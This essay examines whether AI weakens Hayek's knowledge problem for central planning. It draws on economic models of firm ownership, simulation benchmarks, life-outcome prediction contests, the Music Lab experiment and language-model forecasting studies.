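In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) accepted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic for anyone who had all the relevant information. His objection, now called the knowledge problem, is that the facts needed for planning are scattered among people and cannot all be given to one mind.

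Hayek had in mind "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" more than scientific knowledge. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. Such facts change from day to day. Official statistics also omit them, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

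But that person does not know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's solution was the price system. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and its users save tin or switch to substitutes. They would do the same if someone had found a profitable new use for tin, and hardly any of them need to know which of the two has happened, because the price is enough to act on.

Hayek admitted that these adjustments are never perfect, and that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result. Prices also leave out some things people value. Mises noted that someone who calculates the profit from a waterworks will not count the beauty of the waterfall it spoils, except perhaps through lost tourism. The knowledge problem therefore gives reason to expect that markets will use scattered facts better than a central board would, but it does not prove that market results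 are good.

A planner faces four obstacles in collecting facts. Some facts have never been recorded. People know some things that they cannot put into words. They may misreport what they know for their own gain. And some facts do not exist until somebody tries something new. AI helps much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

### A model of who should decide

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting one decision-maker process much more of that data. AI can digitise paper records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts and eye movements, and find patterns that people never noticed. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but analysts at Walmart's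 headquarters may now learn more from till data.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain of two cafés. Each party can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How much effort each makes depends on the share of the resulting income it expects to receive, which depends on who owns the cafés. The parties divide the income by a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds by joining the business, calculated over every order in which the parties could join.

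The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable an extra bit of effort is when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of that effort's value in a single café that the manager could produce without headquarters.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. The three parties can join in six orders. In one order, the manager joins directly after headquarters, before the other manager. In three, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone, because the model does not let the two managers team up without it. In the other two, the manager joins last, and the effort is worth the same whoever owns the cafés. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is therefore

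- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

The first reward is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Owning the cafés never weakens headquarters' own incentive to make an effort, so whenever this condition holds, central ownership produces more in total.

With α = 0.2, the threshold for λ is 1.6. If v = 12 and λ = 2, the manager's reward is 4 under central ownership and 3.2 under local ownership, so central ownership is better. If λ is 1.5 instead, the reward under central ownership falls to 3, and the manager tries harder as an owner. Central ownership might still be better if headquarters' own effort matters enough, because exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary. With α = 0.8, the manager can do well alone, and the threshold rises to 3.4.

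Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. When one manager is absent, headquarters gains nothing from owning that manager's café, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Local ownership is now better, and in the example it gives the manager a reward of 3.2, compared with 2 under central ownership. If AI makes the managers' knowledge transferable, headquarters can own the knowledge together with the cafés, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

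A headquarters can also have too much information to deal with. For N local managers and a headquarters that can process K of their businesses, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 10 of them, λ must exceed about 12. The threshold falls to 2.4 if it can process information from 50, and to 1.2 if it can process information from all 100. A large organisation's capacity to process information can therefore matter more than its managers' independence.

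The model shows why transferable knowledge favours central control, but in it, knowledge is either completely transferable or not transferable at all. It also assumes that the parties can measure the value of what they produce and divide it. This assumption is reasonable for a café chain, which sells coffee and buys ovens at market prices, but an authority that owned every café, oven factory and steelworks would first have to solve Mises's problem of working out what an oven is worth.

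### Large firms as planners

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their earliest example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. A founder said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". In 1987, Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

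American retailing as a whole has also become more concentrated. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The combined share of the four largest retail firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

Most of this happened before today's AI existed, so it is evidence about computers and data in general. Concentration also has other causes, such as investment funds that buy up small businesses and merge them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not hold for more powerful AI. When Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, the shop made no profit and the model made some comically bad choices.

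Some socialist writers go further and treat companies such as Walmart and Amazon as proof that planning works on a large scale. These companies refute the idea that a distant office can never make good use of local facts. But they plan inside a market, so Walmart can look up what a lorry, a warehouse or an hour of labour costs and compare its results with those of its competitors. Mises similarly argued in 1920 that state-owned firms could judge their own improvements only because private firms and market prices surrounded them. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, applies the argument to AI and concludes that planning within a firm is viable only where outside markets generate prices.

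The success of large firms is therefore strong evidence that central offices can coordinate thousands of shops, but only weak evidence that one office could coordinate everything. Nobody knows how far planning could expand before outside prices became uninformative. An economy of a few giant planners would fall somewhere between these two cases. Hayek described a similar arrangement, planning by organised industries, as monopoly, and remarked that many people talked about it but few liked it when they saw it.

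### Unrecorded facts

Computers have reduced the first obstacle more than the others. Booking systems and sensors can now report Hayek's half-empty ships and idle machines within seconds. His argument about statistics has also become weaker, because a database can list each crate with its location and condition instead of lumping different crates together.

In a June 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". He infers that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with such knowledge. This does not follow for facts that a computer can record individually, because records can include facts that averages leave out.

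The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026) gives the example of a farmer who knows that one field drains badly in its south-east corner. The farmer could tell a planner about it, and a moisture sensor could measure it, so this knowledge is merely unrecorded. But someone has to suspect that the corner matters before anyone installs a sensor there. A planner who relies on data also relies on many earlier decisions about what to measure, often made by people with other purposes.

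Some information is out of date by the time it reaches a central planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that vehicles on Mars must act on their own because signals take minutes to arrive from Earth. Delays on Earth rarely matter as much, but they are important in high-speed trading and for drones in combat. In these cases, even a fully automated system has to make decisions locally.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

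Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, keep their balance through small steering corrections that few of them could describe. If planners had to rely on what people can write down, they would miss this knowledge.

Driving was long a standard example. The Cosmos Institute recalls Polanyi's remark that schooling in the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which refutes the strong claim that machines cannot acquire a skill unless someone first explains it. Polanyi's remark is still true, because engineers did not build these cars from theory alone. The software learned from enormous numbers of examples, much as people learn from practice.

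Driving is an unusually favourable case, however, because cameras and other sensors capture most of what a driver reacts to, millions of journeys resemble one another, and a mistake usually becomes obvious within seconds. The Cosmos Institute contrasts this with a bank manager who meets a local business owner and senses that something is wrong. She reacts to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings. Few of these details enter any record, and it may take years to find out whether a loan to him was a good one.

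The Cosmos Institute thinks the difference is one of kind. In its view, the bank manager interprets what she sees through years of experience in the community, and more processing power cannot replace that. It adds that someone has judged what to record in every set of training data, so a system trained on the data always depends on human judgement.

That is true, but it proves less than the Cosmos Institute wants. A few people could decide what to record for a whole banking system, and banks would then no longer need a manager's judgement at every branch. The manager's impression may also be wrong. In the bankruptcy study that Dawes described, a single financial ratio predicted failures better than loan officers did. Those officers judged firms from financial figures, so the study does not show how much a meeting would have added. To find out, researchers would have to record managers' impressions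 before each loan and check whether those impressions improved on a formula.

Rare cases are a more lasting difficulty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that systems trained on past data do best in common situations and can fail in unusual ones, where people often generalise better from a few examples. They expect this human advantage to shrink. The evidence from driving supports that expectation for skills that people use often and in front of sensors, but it provides little evidence about a skill that someone uses twice in a career.

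### Facts that people misreport

A planner also needs honest reports. The 1990 introduction to Mises's essay describes Hayek's doubts about this part of Lange's scheme. Factory managers might cheat, and inspectors could catch them only by working out what each factory could have done with other methods. That work would require an enormous bureaucracy.

Suppose ten factories each need 100 tonnes of steel, and a planner shares out 1,000 tonnes in proportion to what they ask for. If all ten are honest, each gets what it needs. A factory that asks for 200 tonnes while the others stay honest gets 1,000 × 200/1,100, or about 182 tonnes. The other nine then have a reason to exaggerate too. If all ten ask for 200, each gets 100 again, but the planner believes the country needs twice as much steel as it does, an error that more computing power would not correct.

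In a market, a factory that orders steel it does not need has to pay for it. Planners can also make factories pay for what they receive. Suppose three factories want the same crane, which is worth 50 to the first, 40 to the second and 10 to the third. The planner gives it to the factory that reports the highest value, and charges that factory the second-highest reported value. Under this rule, no factory can gain by lying without colluding with another. If all three are honest, the first factory gets the crane and pays 40. If the second claims 60 instead, it wins but pays 50 for something worth 40 to it.

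Economists have extended this idea to more complicated decisions with Groves mechanisms, which charge each participant for the losses its report imposes on others. So the problem of misreporting can sometimes be solved. But the crane example is an auction, and it works only if the factories care about the money they pay, know what the crane is worth to them and don't collude. A planner who relies on auctions also brings back some of the prices and separate decision-makers that central planning was meant to replace.

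AI can help check reports against sensor readings, deliveries and electricity use. But checking how much steel a factory has used is easier than checking how little it could have managed with, and closer checks mean more surveillance. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, the economist Heng-Fu Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but counts truthful reporting, surveillance and the gaming of measurements among the serious problems that remain. Private companies have the same difficulty with their own branches, but they can partly get around it by looking at profits, which are harder to inflate for long than a request for steel.

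### Facts that do not exist yet

Hayek went on to argue that much economic knowledge exists only once competition has created it. When an entrepreneur tries to sell something new, everyone can see from the result whether enough people will buy it at that price. A planner could not have collected this fact before the attempt, because it did not yet exist.

The economist Israel Kirzner added that people can have information without noticing what to do with it. The Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. The toy is a clear container full of marbles, which she could have made in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts, but the idea had not occurred to her. Kirzner thought successful entrepreneurs are people who notice such opportunities.

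Its other example is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, one of the company's founders, had seen people carry large stereos to the beach, and he launched the product over his colleagues' objections. The Cosmos Institute concludes that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because people came to want it partly by seeing it.

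The case is good evidence against planning by survey. But Morita started from an observation of how people behaved, and an algorithm might make similar observations. One success is also weak evidence of how often such hunches are right, because few people remember the products that failed. More importantly, Morita could go ahead although most of the people he consulted thought he was wrong. If one authority had had to approve every experiment and had trusted the surveys, nobody would have found out that the surveys were wrong.

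A planner could pay for many experiments, including some that it expected to fail. Companies already test new prices and designs on small groups of customers, and AI could run far more of these tests. But to get the benefit of competition, the planner would have to let people with conflicting ideas make their own decisions and keep enough resources to try again. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing markets removes the entrepreneurs who drive this process, and that neither AI nor careful planning can replace them. The second claim is less certain, because AI systems might become good entrepreneurs. But an economy in which many of them competed would be decentralised, whether or not people ran the firms.

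*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues that AI models compress patterns from market economies, and that data from outside a market don't show a resource's opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use. Buyers reveal this cost when they bid against one another. If a planner abolished the bidding, a model trained on market data could keep using the old prices for a while, but they would gradually become out of date as tastes and technologies changed.

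### A planner against a market in simulation

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a June 2026 simulation that compares planning with markets under the same conditions. The program creates artificial economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. In each economy, a planner, an ordinary market and a market with stronger protection against shocks are each used to meet people's needs. A separate part of the program then gives each system a loss score, where lower is better, that combines eleven measures such as unmet demand, inequality, pollution and corruption.

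| Result | Planner | Ordinary market | Protected market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand left unmet in a fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner did better in every economy with all 25 sets of weights the program gave to the eleven measures. It also did better in each of another 100 artificial economies. A search for conditions under which it would do worse found none, but made only 18 attempts for each type of economy.

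Fernández Salguero nevertheless concludes that the results do not show that planning is better in the real world, because several design choices favour the planner. The program assigns firms to industries at random, so in a typical simulated economy about two-fifths of the industries have no firm. In a real market, the shortages would attract new firms, but the simulation does not allow any to enter. Running the simulation more times would not correct this, because every run has the same flaw.

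The planner also receives most of the knowledge Hayek thought it could not have. It gets demand figures with an average error of only about 3%, accurate figures for each industry's capacity and the materials each industry needs from the others, and a summary of the "hidden" local information. A special rule makes it supply essential goods first, while the market has no such rationing or emergency reserves. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance. One simplification helps the market, because its firms can produce without buying materials from one another, but the overall effect strongly favours the planner.

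A separate part of the program tests misreporting. It creates 1,500 users who either state their true needs or exaggerate them by between 15% and 140%, and it penalises reports that differ too much from an audit. The audit catches 91% of the exaggerations, and lying makes users worse off on average. But all the users lie at the same time, and each one's share depends on how its report compares with the average. As in the steel example, exaggeration by everyone cannot raise the average share, so the penalties can only make liars worse off on average. The program does not test whether one user gains by lying while the others are honest, which is what matters.

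The benchmark is still useful for showing what a planner would need. A planner with nearly complete and accurate information would easily outperform a market that new firms could not enter. A fair test would start with the facts scattered among households and firms, and require both systems to spend time and resources finding them.

### Taking AI to where the knowledge is

Even a planner with excellent information might use it badly. In his Project Syndicate commentary, Acemoglu points to the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine did not result from a failure to calculate the right allocation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to favour central control, also warn that concentrated economic power can turn into political power.

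Acemoglu adds that private AI companies also centralise knowledge, because much of humanity may come to rely on the same few models for information. He therefore uses Hayek's argument against many of Hayek's followers, arguing that governments may have to regulate AI companies to keep knowledge and decisions dispersed.

The AI company Thinking Machines has drawn a different lesson from Hayek. Its *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026) argued that central planning fails because useful knowledge is tacit, local and short-lived, not because planners lack intelligence. The company makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no relevant facts are hidden. For most other work, it wants organisations to train their own AI models on what they know. It has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells tools for customising models. In the same month, its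 *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model that customers can download and retrain.

Scattered knowledge does not by itself require scattered AI models, because a shopkeeper can describe a local problem to a model that a distant company owns and still make the decision. Ownership matters more for bargaining. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model, a café manager whose knowledge passes to headquarters can no longer earn anything without headquarters, so has less reason to learn anything new.

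Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI could also make headquarters' expertise transferable to local managers, who may then be able to work independently where they could not before. This can be expressed in their model as a higher α. If a café manager with an AI adviser could produce 60% of the value alone instead of 20%, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to prevail where businesses depend heavily on one another, because AI also makes them easier to coordinate.

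## Predicting people and societies

A planner who has collected the facts must predict what will happen under each option. Formulas often predict better than experts, but the planner also needs to know how accurate the best forecasts are.

### A contest to predict six outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict what would happen to American families. The contest used data from a study of children born in large cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, and later teachers and the children themselves, from each child's birth to age 15. They also visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary and reading. Researchers had already published more than 750 articles based on these data.

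The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from age 15:

- the child's average school grade
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family had lost its home through eviction
- how much material hardship the household suffered
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
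- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. The organisers kept some of the answers secret until the contest ended, so nobody could adjust a method to fit them. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning.

The organisers scored the predictions by R-squared, which compares them with the crudest possible forecast, giving every family the average of the training data:

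R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the training average. Suppose three children have grades of 2, 3 and 4, and the training average is 3. Predicting 3 for everyone gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. Predicting 2.5, 3 and 3.5 gives a total of 0.5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

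The best predictions in the contest had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. With an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

The extra data and complex methods also added little. The organisers' benchmark used just four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many others.

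The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not improve accuracy substantially. Most methods failed on the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes. For example, the teams made large errors for families who faced eviction and small ones for families who did not.

These results apply to six outcomes in one study, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. But the task was easier than real forecasting, because the teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of similar families, which a planner who wanted to act when the children were nine would not have had.

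### Why the predictions failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families to find out what was missing from the data. They focused on school grades and chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. To avoid leading questions, the main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

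Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. They call the first irreducible error, which is the variation in grades among children whose recorded facts are all identical. These children must receive the same prediction, so no method can remove this error without new information. The second part, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such children.

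Suppose two children have identical records but grades of 2.0 and 3.0. The best prediction for both is 2.5, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25. An algorithm that predicts 2.7 adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.29. A better algorithm could remove the 0.04 but not the 0.25.

Some irreducible error comes from facts that nobody recorded. A girl the researchers call Lola had an average grade of 3.75, while the algorithm predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning during a difficult time, and her grandparents had helped her enrol in a better school, but the survey had not captured this support. The survey recorded other facts too coarsely. Another girl, Hennessey, had an average of 1.25, while the algorithm predicted 2.71. At age nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. That answer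 did not distinguish ordinary coolness from a home with physical fights and police visits.

Other errors came from events that even a more detailed survey could not have recorded, because they happened after the last survey at age nine. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles usually did well at an online school, but in the term used to measure his grades he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15.

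Learning error, by contrast, comes from having too few cases for the number of possible patterns. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the same research, gives the example of an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and allows only pairs of them to interact. An algorithm would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities, and the contest supplied grades for only 2,121 children. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error but make learning harder, so a planner may need both more facts about each person and records of many more people.

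The interviews cannot show how much each cause contributed. People can also find a convincing explanation for almost any result once they know it, and Bella might have struggled even if her father had lived. But the researchers found no small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

### Births and careers

A more recent contest used far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict, from data up to 2020, which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey about health, values and plans for children. Others used government registers covering the whole population, including its income, housing and family ties.

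Few people have a child in any three-year period, so a model could be right about most people by always predicting "no child". Sivak and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the people who had a child the model identified, and how many of the people it picked out actually had one. If the shares are a and b, F1 is 2ab/(a + b), and a perfect model scores 1.

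| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes for training | about 4 million | 987 |
| People held out for the final test | about 1 million | 395 |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 using only stated plans for children | not available | 0.64 |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Parents the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Correct among those it picked out | 55% | 91% |

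The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because more people in the survey had children. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model still did no better. A person's stated plans were more useful for prediction than decades of official records. This supports Hayek's view that people have useful knowledge that a central office lacks, although in this case a planner could get much of it by asking them.

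More data of the same kind would probably not help much. The register model improved little after the first 100,000 training cases. A language model trained on life histories scored 0.57, slightly below the best conventional method. These submissions date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. But very different methods missed many of the same people, which suggests that the records lacked important facts.

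Sivak and colleagues also estimated how far chance in human reproduction limits such predictions. They simulated a population in which everyone acted on fixed plans, and chance alone determined when couples conceived, whether a pregnancy led to a birth and whether contraception failed. Even a model with all the relevant facts reached an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey population, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so this kind of chance explains only part of its error. The simulation left out chance in people's jobs, health and relationships, which would lower the maximum score further.

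Other outcomes are easier to predict. *Social Rigidity Across and Within Generations* (Zheng and Cheng, 2025) used about 4,000 variables to predict Americans' earnings and occupations in middle age or later. Its models predicted better than the simple average by about 10% to 50%, depending on the outcome. Wages and occupational status were more predictable than total income. Information about early careers helped considerably, probably because a person's job at 30 often leads to the one they have at 50.

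Language models can also improve predictions when large registers are not available. For *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany, written out as text. Given a history cut off at a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. The gain was much larger when the prediction also had to include the person's age at the event (35.3% versus 15.0%). However, some events are easy to predict. For example, the next event after the start of military service is almost always its end.

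*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that prediction error is irreducible only relative to the information researchers have. Better measurements, new kinds of data and better models could all reduce it, and nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is pure chance. This is a good reason not to treat the scores in these contests as permanent limits. But the true limit might still be low, so the argument also undermines confidence that everything will become predictable. People who claim that algorithms can calculate everything need evidence of accurate predictions, which they do not yet have for most individual outcomes.

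### The same songs in eight worlds

What happens to a society also depends on how people influence one another. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that ran the same small society several times. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

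Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their choices measured each song's appeal. The website assigned the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any large differences between the worlds had to come from the order of events and the influence of earlier choices.

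The worlds produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs also became more dominant when people could see the download counts. Both effects were stronger in another version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

A simple model shows how this can happen even when two songs are equally good. Each song starts with one download, and every new listener chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After 1,000 listeners, every possible split is equally likely, so 990 to 10 is as likely as 500 to 500. At the start, even someone who knew everything about the songs and the rule could only guess the winner. Predicting it would be much easier after the first hundred choices, because each later choice changes the shares less.

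*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the popularity rankings so that unpopular songs seemed to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The Music Lab results are strong evidence that better information about products and customers cannot always produce a good forecast. They apply best where people copy one another, as with music, fashions and perhaps political movements. Demand for flour or hospital beds depends much less on what strangers have chosen. Music Lab's participants also risked nothing by copying others, but Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and critics add to it.

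### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Small differences can also grow without any social influence. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout, which had rounded one value from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first, then diverged completely.

In such a system, a small initial error e₀ grows roughly exponentially at a rate k. After a time t, it has become e₀ × e^(kt). If a forecast is useful until its error reaches a tolerated size E, its horizon T is the time at which e₀ × e^(kT) = E, which gives

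T = (1/k) × ln(E/e₀)

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the horizon only slowly. Making them a thousand times as accurate adds ln(1,000)/k, or about 6.9/k, to the horizon. Suppose errors double every two days, so k is about 0.35 per day, and the initial error is a hundredth of what the forecaster can tolerate. The horizon is then about 13 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it by 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add 20 more. Faster computers can't reduce k, because it is a property of the system.

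Some social processes behave in a similar way. An epidemic in which infections double every seven days grows 64-fold in six weeks, while one in which they double every six days grows 128-fold. A one-day error in the doubling time therefore makes the six-week forecast wrong by a factor of two. The forecaster can correct the error as new cases come in, but a hospital may have to order equipment before then.

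The formula is only an analogy when applied to a whole society. It assumes that forecasters know the laws of the system, that those laws stay the same and that errors grow at a steady rate. Nobody has measured a k for a country. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found many statistical regularities in societies but still lack a unified framework connecting individual interactions to large-scale behaviour. *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) argues that there can be no strict social laws, because people can react to them.

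Disturbances can also die out. Charles's grades recovered once his mother sent him back upstairs, whereas the death of Bella's father had lasting effects. Habits, laws and stocks of goods keep many parts of society stable, so a planner may be able to predict next winter's electricity demand fairly well without knowing who will win the next election. Planners whose decisions are easy to change can also avoid long forecasts by revising their plans often, but this does not work for a power station that takes ten years to build.

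### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the long-term future of a society is unpredictable even in principle. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on those discoveries.

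The argument depends on the claim about future discoveries, which Popper defended on logical grounds: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the example of a Stone Age person predicting the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person has to describe a wheel, and in doing so invents it. Popper thought the same limit applied to calculating machines, because a machine that could work out its future results in advance would already have them.

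This argument is convincing for the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that a discovery will come, or what it will make possible, without knowing how it will work. For decades, chipmakers forecast how many components would fit on a chip before anyone knew how to make such chips. A more capable machine might also foresee what human scientists were about to find. But it would then already have that knowledge, and its own later discoveries would be just as hard to foresee.

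Popper's premise about the influence of knowledge is also weaker over short periods. The number of children who will start school in four years depends mainly on births that have already happened, and hardly at all on future science. Popper accepted such limited forecasts, including economic predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which governments make small changes, check the results and correct mistakes.

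His argument therefore rules out a complete plan for the distant future but not planning in general. If machines made discoveries much faster, planners could ignore future knowledge only over shorter periods.

### Language models as respondents and forecasters

The contests described above all tested predictions of what would happen under existing conditions, but a planner also needs to predict the effects of changing those conditions. For example, a planner can't tell from a model that identifies which families face eviction whether a rent subsidy would keep them in their homes. Researchers usually find out by running an experiment, and some now use language models to predict the results of experiments.

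In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments and asked it how different groups of participants would respond. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was just as high for experiments that had not been published before GPT-4's training ended, so the model was not just remembering the results. GPT-4 was predicting average effects, mostly of short messages on people's stated attitudes. The results are good evidence that a language model can help a government choose which leaflet to test, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a new pension system.

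Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as that person. The model matched about 69% of the person's answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. Models that knew only a person's basic demographic details reached 71% on the same scale. The interviews therefore improved accuracy a lot, but people's answers about their opinions are easier to imitate than the choices they make over several years.

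Törnberg and Uitermark are sceptical of using such simulated people to study whole societies. Language models are trained on much of social science, so the simulated people may simply reproduce published findings when placed in a well-known situation. A simulation can then look realistic without showing how people would behave in a new situation. The training texts also represent some groups and languages much better than others. Researchers can guard against the first problem by testing models on unpublished experiments, as Hewitt and colleagues did, but they have no comparable test for a society that does not yet exist.

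Forecasts of world events are a cleaner test because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters submit their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model tested scored 0.101. The institute expected models to catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued.

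AI models may therefore already forecast as well as the best human forecasters. That would be a strong reason to use them, since they are cheaper and can answer thousands of questions a day. But superforecasters make many mistakes, and a model that matched them would still be far from predicting everything that matters in a society.

### When averages are enough

Optimists can reply that planners seldom need to know what will happen to each person. A health service deciding how many midwives to hire only needs to know how many births to expect. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 15% chance of having a child, independently of one another. The expected number of parents is 1,500, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 36, so the actual number will almost always be between 1,400 and 1,600, even though nobody knows which people will become parents.

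*Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) used 1940 census records to predict how long 121,000 American men born in 1910 would live. College graduates lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. But among the men held out for testing, the best model explained only 1.3% of the variation in lifespan (R² = 0.013). Many graduates died before 70, and many men with little schooling lived past 90. The study included only men who died between 64 and 95 and used no health data, so better predictions are possible. Even so, a pension fund could use the average difference between the groups, but it would be almost no help to an individual deciding when to retire.

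The best defence of the calculability claim against the failures in the prediction contests is that individual errors average out across a large population, and much of ordinary government relies on this. But averaging removes only independent errors. If each of a million people has a 15% chance of becoming a parent, random variation would typically move the total about 360 away from the expected 150,000. If a recession lowered everyone's chance to 13%, the forecast would be wrong by 20,000, and including more people would not help. Planners most need good forecasts during wars, pandemics and financial crises, when many people's circumstances change together.

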